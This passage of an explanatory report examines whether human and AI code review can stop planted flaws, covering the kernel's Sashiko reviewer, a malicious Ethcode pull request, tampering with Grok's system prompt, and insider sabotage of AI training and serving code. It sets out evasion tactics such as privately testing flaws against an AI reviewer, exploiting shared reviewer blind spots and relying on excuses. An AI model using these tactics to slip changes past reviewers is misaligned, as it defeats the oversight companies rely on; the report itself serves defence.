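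The wording of a tag can affect who reads the code. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, pointed out that a maintainer treats some people's tags as a sign that he needn't look at the patch. If a maintainer trusted Sashiko's tag that much, a patch that only its author had read could enter the kernel. Jani Nikula expected his part of the kernel, which deals with graphics, to keep requiring two people for each change, whatever an AI reviewer concluded.

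A clean report from Sashiko lowers the risk that a patch contains a bug, but not by enough to replace a human reviewer. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patches contain a bug, and Sashiko finds 54 of them but also comments on a fifth of the 900 patches without one. It then reports nothing on 46 patches with a bug and 720 without, so about 6% of the patches with a clean report still contain a bug, compared with 10% of all patches before the review.

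Some patches may have had no human reviewer. During the argument with Morton, Pedro Falcato objected that the project was about to require AI review even though it didn't require review by its human experts. Morton answered that very little unreviewed code got in, apart from a few special cases. Mike Rapoport then posted counts for the six kernel releases from 6.10 to 6.15, leaving out the largest special case. Between 24% and 40% of the memory-management changes in each release had no recorded review. Somebody may have read them without adding a tag, but even a mediocre AI reviewer could be a real gain for changes like these.

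### Ethcode, which passed two reviewers

Ethcode is an add-on for the code editor VS Code, used by programmers who write smart contracts. By June 2025 it had nearly 6,000 installations but had received no updates for nine months. On 17 June, a GitHub user called Airez299, whose account was created that day, opened a pull request to modernise it. The pull request contained 43 commits and changed about 4,000 lines.

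A member of the organisation behind Ethcode reviewed the pull request, and so did GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot. ReversingLabs, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that the two reviewers asked for some minor changes and otherwise found nothing suspicious. It doesn't separate the human's comments from Copilot's or say whether the human had seen Copilot's review before accepting the code.

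Two of the 4,000 lines were malicious. One made Ethcode download an extra package with almost the same name as one it already used. The other loaded that package, which secretly fetched and ran a program from a file-sharing site. ReversingLabs had not worked out what the program did, but suspected it stole cryptocurrency. Microsoft had removed the add-on from its marketplace by 26 June.

The harmful code was in the package, so both reviewers could have read all 4,000 lines perfectly without seeing it. Similarly, a reviewer of the xz repository would not have seen the part that activated the back door. But the two reviewers' diff did show a new package from an unknown source, and anyone who downloaded it would have found deliberately scrambled code. ReversingLabs sells software that detects such changes, so it has an interest in stressing how little a reader could see.

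This case from 2025 shows that a human and an AI reviewer can share a blind spot. But a single case is weak evidence of how often current AI reviewers miss an attack, and a reviewer with permission to open new packages might well have caught this one.

### Twice as many changes to review

AI tools also help people write code faster, which leaves more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

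| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 (baseline) | 2.0 times as many |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, so the shares understate the change. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. The number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to 99. People at this company were also reviewing more, and the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65. Near the end of the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

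The company provided unlimited AI tools and pushed hard for their use, so other companies may have changed less. But some open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little standing in a project got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. An unknown attacker might therefore face less suspicion from reviewers than kernel maintainers' experience with strangers suggests.

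AI-written changes can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance.

### What flat merge and revert rates show

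Despite all this, the company's results looked good. The share of pull requests it merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems justified, because if careless review had let through a lot of code that broke quickly, the company would probably have had to undo more of it.

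These rates are almost useless for measuring how well reviewers catch planted flaws. The merge rate measures how many changes are accepted, so a reviewer who approved everything would raise it. He et al. similarly argue that the rate means little once the standard for acceptance has changed.

Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the better an attacker hides a flaw, the less likely her change is to be reverted. The study also ended ten months after the order to double output, while one of the flaws Wu and Lu describe stayed in the kernel for five years.

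Even if the company discovered the attacks, they would be too few to noticeably change the revert rate. If ten of the 196,212 pull requests had contained planted flaws and the company had reverted all ten, the share of pull requests reverted would have risen by about 0.005 percentage points.

### Do people read less carefully after an AI approves?

At this company, human comments became rarer as AI reviews became more common. Each person also had twice as much to review, which could explain the drop even if people didn't rely on the AI reviewer.

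*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI reviewer in industry, quotes one developer who feared that colleagues would ignore other problems, assuming the bot would have reported them. This is one person's worry, so it doesn't show how often that happens, if at all.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which AI-written reviews changed where expert developers looked. The developers found more minor problems but did not find a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time. This is mildly encouraging for an attacker, since a reviewer who is busy with an AI's minor complaints may spend less time on the lines containing the planted flaw. But the experiment measured the effect of the AI's comments, so it doesn't show what happens when the AI reports no problems.

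In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The paper emphasizes a larger rise of 14.5 points, but that figure compares people's earliest reviews with the highest-numbered ones, which come mostly from the people who reviewed the most, so the 6.7-point rise is safer to rely on. The agents also improved during those months, and it is reasonable to approve better code more often. The study concerns trust in AI authors, which may differ from trust in AI reviewers.

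It therefore seems likely that a clean AI report makes people less careful, but this has not been established. A fairly simple experiment could test it. Developers would review the same changes with planted flaws, and a random half would first see an AI review that reported no problems. The difference between the two groups' detection rates would measure how much relying on the AI review reduces detection.

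Corbet (2026) warns in *Development tools* that Google may one day stop paying for Sashiko. He hopes kernel developers will not have lost the ability to review patches themselves by then.

### The author can ask the same reviewer

Sashiko is the first reviewer the kernel's defenders have had that reads nearly every patch and doesn't get tired. They can also rerun it as it improves. Its score on past bugs rose by about 20 percentage points in a couple of months, so a flaw that passed in January might have been caught in March. Sashiko also reports old bugs near a new patch, so an attacker who wants a flaw to last for years has to get it past later versions of Sashiko too.

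But an attacker can use Sashiko too. Its local mode reviews a patch on the author's own computer and sends no email. This lets honest contributors correct their mistakes in private, but it also lets an attacker test flaws and submit only one that Sashiko misses.

Sashiko can give different results on the same patch, so one clean private run doesn't guarantee a clean public run, but several come close. Suppose an attacker has 100 possible flaws. Sashiko would report 50 of them in half of its runs and the other 50 in one run out of ten, so it would detect 30% on average. The attacker runs Sashiko five times on each flaw and drops any that it reports even once. About 31 flaws are left, nearly all from the group that is harder to detect, and the public review would catch only 12% of them on average.

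The table combines this example with a human reviewer who has a 21% chance of recognising the flaw, the rate for the holiday flaw in the 2021 experiment. It assumes that the human and the AI miss flaws independently.

| Who reads the change | Detection rate, untested flaw | Detection rate, flaw tested beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 21% | 21% |
| An AI, and a human who doesn't read after a clean report | 30% | 12% |
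| An AI, and a human who reads as carefully as before | 45% | 30% |

Adding an AI reviewer always helps if the human reviewer keeps reading the code. If the human stops, the AI still helps catch flaws that nobody has tested on it, which include nearly all honest mistakes. But against an attacker who has tested her flaw on the AI, the project would be worse off than with no AI reviewer. A company could easily miss this because it would be seeing fewer ordinary bugs.

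Text inside a change can also mislead an AI reviewer, which is why Chen and colleagues treat everything in a pull request as untrustworthy.

A project can make it harder for attackers to test planted flaws in advance by adding a second AI reviewer and keeping its model and instructions private, much as Wheeler proposed keeping some of his countermeasures secret. This should work fairly well against outsiders, but an employee may be able to run the private reviewer too, since companies usually want their programmers to check their work before asking a colleague to read it.

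## Whether review can stop an insider who changes training or serving code

An employee of an AI developer who wants to plant a flaw has two main targets: training code, which produces a model from data, and serving code, which runs the finished model for users. Review has a reasonable chance of stopping a harmful change to serving code if nobody can bypass it. It is less likely to stop a harmful change to training code, because a reviewer can understand every line of the change and still not know what it will do to the model.

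### Why reading training code is not enough

Before training, filters remove unwanted examples from the data. A program then runs the model on many examples and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. To reduce the loss, the program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A settings file controls details such as the size of each adjustment.

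The use-after-free that Wu and Lu planted in a kernel patch broke a rule that applies to every C program, so a reviewer who followed the memory through the code could have proved that the patch was wrong. Few such rules exist for a loss, a filter or a setting. Suppose a filter removes documents with a quality score below 0.80, and a colleague proposes raising the limit to 0.85. Anyone can read that diff in a few seconds, but it doesn't show the documents that score between 0.80 and 0.85, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the change is a good idea. The tests will pass as long as the filter applies the new limit correctly.

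A bad change may make the model only slightly worse, which is hard to distinguish from chance. For example, if a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, the choice of questions alone can move that score by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Developers can reduce this noise by asking both versions of a model the same questions, but two training runs with the same code can also turn out differently. A kernel developer can build the kernel with and without a patch and compare the two, but repeating a large training run to check one setting could take weeks and cost a great deal.

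The test itself can also be wrong. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) found 262 defects across 63 of the 64 test problems in a benchmark of how well models write scientific code. Some were typing errors, while others took knowledge of physics or mathematics to detect. Twelve models scored 45–60% on the problems' individual steps before the corrections and 84–98% after them. A company that used the original benchmark to check whether a training change had harmed its model would have had a much less reliable check than it thought.

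Reviewers may also never see the code behind an important decision. Researchers commonly test an idea by editing their own copy of the training code and running it without review. If the experiment favours a new filter limit, for example, the researcher proposes that limit for the main code. The reviewer sees a one-line change and an encouraging result, and has to trust the experiment. If an insider has tampered with the experiment, the diff contains no flaw for the reviewer to find.

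Flaws in training code are also harder to undo. A kernel bug disappears when users install a corrected version, but correcting the training code does not fix a model that has already been trained, because the flaw's effect is in its weights.

Some training faults are easy to notice, and an insider who wanted to stay hidden would avoid causing them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, which traced it to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours.

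### Serving changes take effect at once

Serving code includes the system prompt, the plain-language instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. Changes to serving code are often short and affect users as soon as the company releases them, without a training run. The company can usually reverse them just as quickly.

An honest mistake in training or serving code can be hard to find. Anthropic's Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning as a record of why it took each step. On 26 March 2026, the company released a change to make it cheaper for users to return to a session after more than an hour away. The program was supposed to discard the old reasoning once, but a bug made it discard reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working without the record of why it had taken earlier steps.

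Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and internal use by staff. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce, and the company didn't fix it until 10 April.

That took 15 days, even though the bug annoyed users and gave them good reason to report it. A planted flaw that affected only a rare kind of request might produce no complaints.

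Anthropic later gave the faulty pull requests to two versions of its AI reviewer. The Opus 4.7 version found the bug when it could also read the other repositories involved, while the Opus 4.6 version did not. One bug is too little evidence to judge either model's detection rate, and the company already knew which changes to test. But the result is consistent with the Chromium OS records, in which reviewers seemed to miss flaws that depended on code outside the diff.

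A second mistake was a clearly worded line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April. It instructed the model to keep its text between steps to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the instruction had lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. Serving changes are easier to read than training changes, but a prompt's effect on a model is also statistical, and a reviewer can't work it out from the wording.

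### A prompt change that avoided review at xAI

Some harmful prompts are obvious to anyone who reads them. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt that xAI's chatbot Grok used to answer people on X. The new prompt told it to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that Grok's answers that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa.

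xAI called the change unauthorised. In the statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, the company wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It did not name the person responsible or explain how they had done it.

A reviewer would very probably have recognised the change to xAI's prompt as wrong, because it was a short instruction in plain English that violated the company's own policies. The incident is therefore not evidence that reviewers miss bad changes. As with the xz back door, nobody independent had to approve the change before it took effect. xAI's rules required review, but its systems evidently accepted an unreviewed prompt.

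xAI promised to stop employees from changing Grok's prompts without review, to publish the prompts on GitHub and, according to Cheddar, to set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Publication lets outsiders look for a hostile instruction, but they cannot confirm that the published prompt is the one Grok is using. In July 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked xAI which of the promised checks it had introduced.

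### Review at a company where AI writes most of the code

Anthropic has published more about how it reviews its code. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged into production, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic writes that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site.

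Like Sashiko's test on old kernel bugs, this test left out every bug that people had caught, so it can't show whether Claude reviews code better than people do. The bugs also came from a consumer product rather than training code. Anthropic's article gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't specify which changes need a person's approval.

In a 2026 interview with Fortune, Boris Cherny of Anthropic described Claude Code as fully writing, reviewing and security-scanning itself. He was talking about one product, and his remark doesn't establish company policy. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook the same things both times.

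AI-written code also makes it less clear who counts as the author. Suppose an employee tells Claude what to write, reads the result and approves it. The company might count her as the reviewer, since Claude wrote the code. If she is the attacker, no independent person has read the change. A rule against approving one's own work therefore has to treat the person who directs the AI as an author.

The insider also has a better excuse if somebody finds the flaw. At a company where Claude writes most of the code, "Claude wrote that line and I missed it" will usually be true. The company could keep the record of her session with Claude and check what she asked for, though a careful insider would word her requests innocently.

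After the April problems, Anthropic announced tighter controls on Claude Code's system prompt. It promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the prompt, measure the effect of individual lines, and make changes easier to audit. Any change that might make the model less capable would get a trial period and a gradual release. The company designed these controls for honest mistakes, but they should also make it harder for an insider to quickly change the prompt for everyone.

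### RAND's two-person rule

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, contains the most detailed public recommendations. It describes five levels of security, each with a list of measures. Level three is the lowest that should stop an insider such as a disgruntled employee.

At this level, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, whether through a "force submit" feature, direct access to the files, or a known weakness in the system. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they are carried out. The company should frequently compare its running software with a protected reference copy, and a mismatch could reveal a change that skipped review.

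The fourth level adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights. RAND is concerned about an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers and could otherwise propose and approve a change in one night. If xAI had enforced such a rule for Grok's prompt, its staff would have had a full working day to notice the new text.

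RAND wrote these measures to prevent the theft of weights, and states that protecting a system's integrity is "not the focus" of its report. One arrangement it accepts at the third level lets approved researchers run any code they like on the weights, as long as very little data can leave the machine. That limit is a sensible defence against theft because the weights are enormous, but it does little against an insider who wants to damage the model, since she doesn't need to take anything out.

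RAND also recommends SLSA, a standard for proving how a piece of software was built, but warns that it doesn't rule out malicious source code. SLSA can help show that a program came from the approved build process, but a flaw that two colleagues have approved will still pass that check.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later guidance, is also about secrecy. It extends the 2024 framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, which a rival could learn from source code or even a short conversation. Protecting this knowledge can conflict with review. If a company lets only five people read its most valuable training code, each change has at most four possible reviewers, and they probably know one another well.

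### An insider who can try again

Even if a company enforces the two-person rule perfectly, an insider still succeeds if the reviewer doesn't recognise the flaw. A reviewer who spots it may also take it for an honest mistake.

Let *p* be the chance that somebody recognises a planted flaw before the company accepts the change, and *e* the chance that the company then excuses it as a mistake. Each attempt ends in one of three ways:

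- Nobody recognises the flaw, and she succeeds. The chance is 1 − *p*.
- Somebody recognises it but excuses it, and she can try again. The chance is *pe*.
- Somebody recognises it as an attack, which ends her attempts. The chance is *p*(1 − *e*).

If *S* is her overall chance of success, then *S* = (1 − *p*) + *peS*, because an excused attempt puts her back where she started. Solving for *S* gives

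*S* = (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *pe*)

| Chance of recognising each flaw (*p*) | No flaw excused (*e* = 0) | Half excused (*e* = 0.5) | Nine in ten excused (*e* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 79% | 88% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 9% |

About 21% of unwarned developers found the holiday flaw, and AI reviewers caught about 50% of flaws in single changes in the PRWeaver benchmark. At either rate, an insider with good excuses is very likely to succeed eventually. Even at a 99% detection rate, she has a 9% chance of eventually succeeding if her colleagues excuse nine in ten of the flaws they catch.

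Raising *p* may be difficult for training code, where reviewers struggle to tell good changes from bad ones. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, telling reviewers to look for security problems greatly improved detection, but both flaws were of types that security engineers already knew. A filter limit set slightly too high isn't a known type of flaw that a reviewer can look for.

The company may find it easier to lower *e*, because excuses become less believable as they accumulate. At *p* = 0.99 and *e* = 0.9, the insider makes about nine attempts on average before she succeeds or the company exposes her. Nine odd mistakes by one person should look suspicious if somebody counts them, but nobody may notice the pattern if a different colleague catches each one and just asks for a correction.

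Keeping a record of recognised flaws is useful alongside good detection but can't replace it. Suppose the company keeps one and its investigation always exposes her at the third recognised flaw. Her chance of success is then (1 − *p*)(1 + *pe* + *p*²*e*²). At *p* = 0.99 and *e* = 0.9, it falls from 9% to just under 3%. At *p* = 0.5 it falls only from 91% to 83%, because she usually succeeds before reviewers have recognised three flaws.

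Honest programmers also make more than three mistakes, so a third entry should lead to a closer reading of the person's work rather than an accusation, which could be mistaken, as one was in the kernel project in 2021.

Other signs, such as an employee's worrying behaviour, can make a record more informative. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data. Those cases were thefts that led to conviction, so the share may differ for sabotage that leaves no missing files.

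### A second reviewer with the same blind spots

A company might try to raise the chance of catching a planted flaw by requiring a second reviewer. If each reviewer recognises 50 out of 100 planted flaws, and they miss flaws independently, together they recognise 75.

If the two reviewers trained together and neither can recognise 40 of the 100 flaws, each again recognises 50, or five-sixths of the other 60. Together they recognise about 58, and ten such reviewers could recognise at most 60. With nine in ten flaws excused, the second reviewer lowers the insider's chance of success from 91% to 88%, while a reviewer whose misses were independent would lower it to 77%.

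These figures apply if the insider picks her flaws at random. If she has worked with both reviewers for years and knows what they overlook, she can choose from the 40, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

AI reviewers can also miss errors that a different model would catch. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

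The result may reflect GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than the difference between the models, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so an outside reviewer also has to be competent. The study is a single-author preprint, and Song could not fully verify the records of Claude's reviews. None of the material reviewed was machine-learning research code.

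More capable models may not make more independent mistakes. Song cites a study of over 350 language models, largely on multiple-choice tests, in which the mistakes of larger and more accurate models were more alike. If the same is true of code review, a company that replaces its two AI reviewers with the two best on the market could gain accuracy but lose some of the benefit of having two.

RAND's rule doesn't require the two people who approve a change to have different skills. For a change to training code, it would make sense for one reviewer to understand the statistics and the other to understand the machines and permissions involved, so that each might catch what the other would miss.

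### One true alarm among a hundred

Stricter review usually produces more false alarms. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes, one of which contains a planted flaw. Its reviewer is certain to flag that change but also flags 1% of the sound ones. The security team receives about 101 alarms, all but one of them false.

If the alarms arrive in random order, the team will on average dismiss 50 false ones before reaching the real one. The quickest way to settle an alarm is to ask the author what the code is for, but the insider will have an answer ready.

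False alarms also increase with the amount of code. If AI tools led the company to merge eight times as many changes, the same reviewer would raise about 800 false alarms, and the one planted flaw would be even harder to pick out.

A company can improve these odds by concentrating review on the changes that could do the most harm. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 changes can affect a released model's data, training settings or system prompt. A 1% false-alarm rate then gives about five false alarms, few enough for someone to run the code and check the author's explanation against other evidence. This works only if the planted flaw is among the 500, and an insider has a strong incentive to look for a file that affects the model but that the company hasn't selected for closer review.

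### Making review binding

Review can do little to stop an insider who can run unreviewed code or approve her own changes, so the measures below address those two problems first.

| Measure | What the company would enforce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only reviewed code may run | Machines that train or serve released models refuse any code, setting or prompt without a recorded approval | Small experiments, whose results can still influence decisions |
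| No self-approval | Approvals from the author, her other accounts or AI agents she directs don't count, and any later edit cancels earlier approvals | Two insiders who cooperate, or a colleague who approves without reading |
| Records of near-misses | Someone outside the team keeps a list of the flaws that reviewers recognise in sensitive code, with their authors | Flaws that nobody recognises |
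| Delay and gradual release | A change waits at least a day, then reaches a few users before the rest | Harm that is too rare or too slow to show in a trial |

The first measure matters most. It would have stopped the change to Grok's prompt regardless of how well xAI's reviewers read. It has to cover settings and prompts as well as programs, because an insider can use either to change what a program does without editing its code.

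Requiring review for every experiment would slow research badly, and most experiments never affect a released model. A reasonable compromise is to let researchers run unreviewed code on separate machines, but to repeat any experiment that decides a change to the main training run. The repeat would use reviewed code, and preferably a different person would run it. The company would also have to keep data and weights from unreviewed experiments out of the released model.

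The rule on later edits also has a drawback, because it prohibits the small corrections that Google trusts authors to make after an LGTM. That trust seems worth keeping for most code, but extending it to the few files that control a model's training or its system prompt would be a mistake.

Emergencies need a separate rule. When Anthropic withdrew its faulty prompt line, a 24-hour wait would have prolonged the harm. A company could exempt exact reversals from the delay but, like Chromium, still require a second person to approve them.

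The person who controls the system that enforces these rules could be the insider, as the lottery's security director was. The two-person rule should therefore also cover changes to the review system itself. RAND recommends giving outside testers employee credentials so that they can look for ways an insider might attack. These testers could try to get a harmless, unreviewed change running on the protected machines. Unlike a detection rate, the result would be a clear yes or no.

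### Harms that review cannot see

Reviewers read changes to code, but an insider can do harm without making any, by stealing the model's weights, keeping quiet about a real fault they notice, or approving an accomplice's change as its reviewer. The contents of the training data may also escape review, because a single correct line of code can add millions of pages of documents.

Changes that are sound individually can also do harm together. Anthropic reported that its instruction to write less hurt coding quality when combined with other prompt changes. A reviewer might have approved each change separately without making an identifiable mistake. Testing the whole system can reveal such effects, but only on the kinds of task the tests include.

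Review is weakest when the company's leaders want the harmful change. If they decide that a chatbot should favour one political answer, an employee who reviews the prompt will probably check only whether it produces that answer. Requiring two signatures and a day's delay won't help when everyone with authority has agreed. Publishing the prompt would be more useful, because people outside the company could read the instruction and object.
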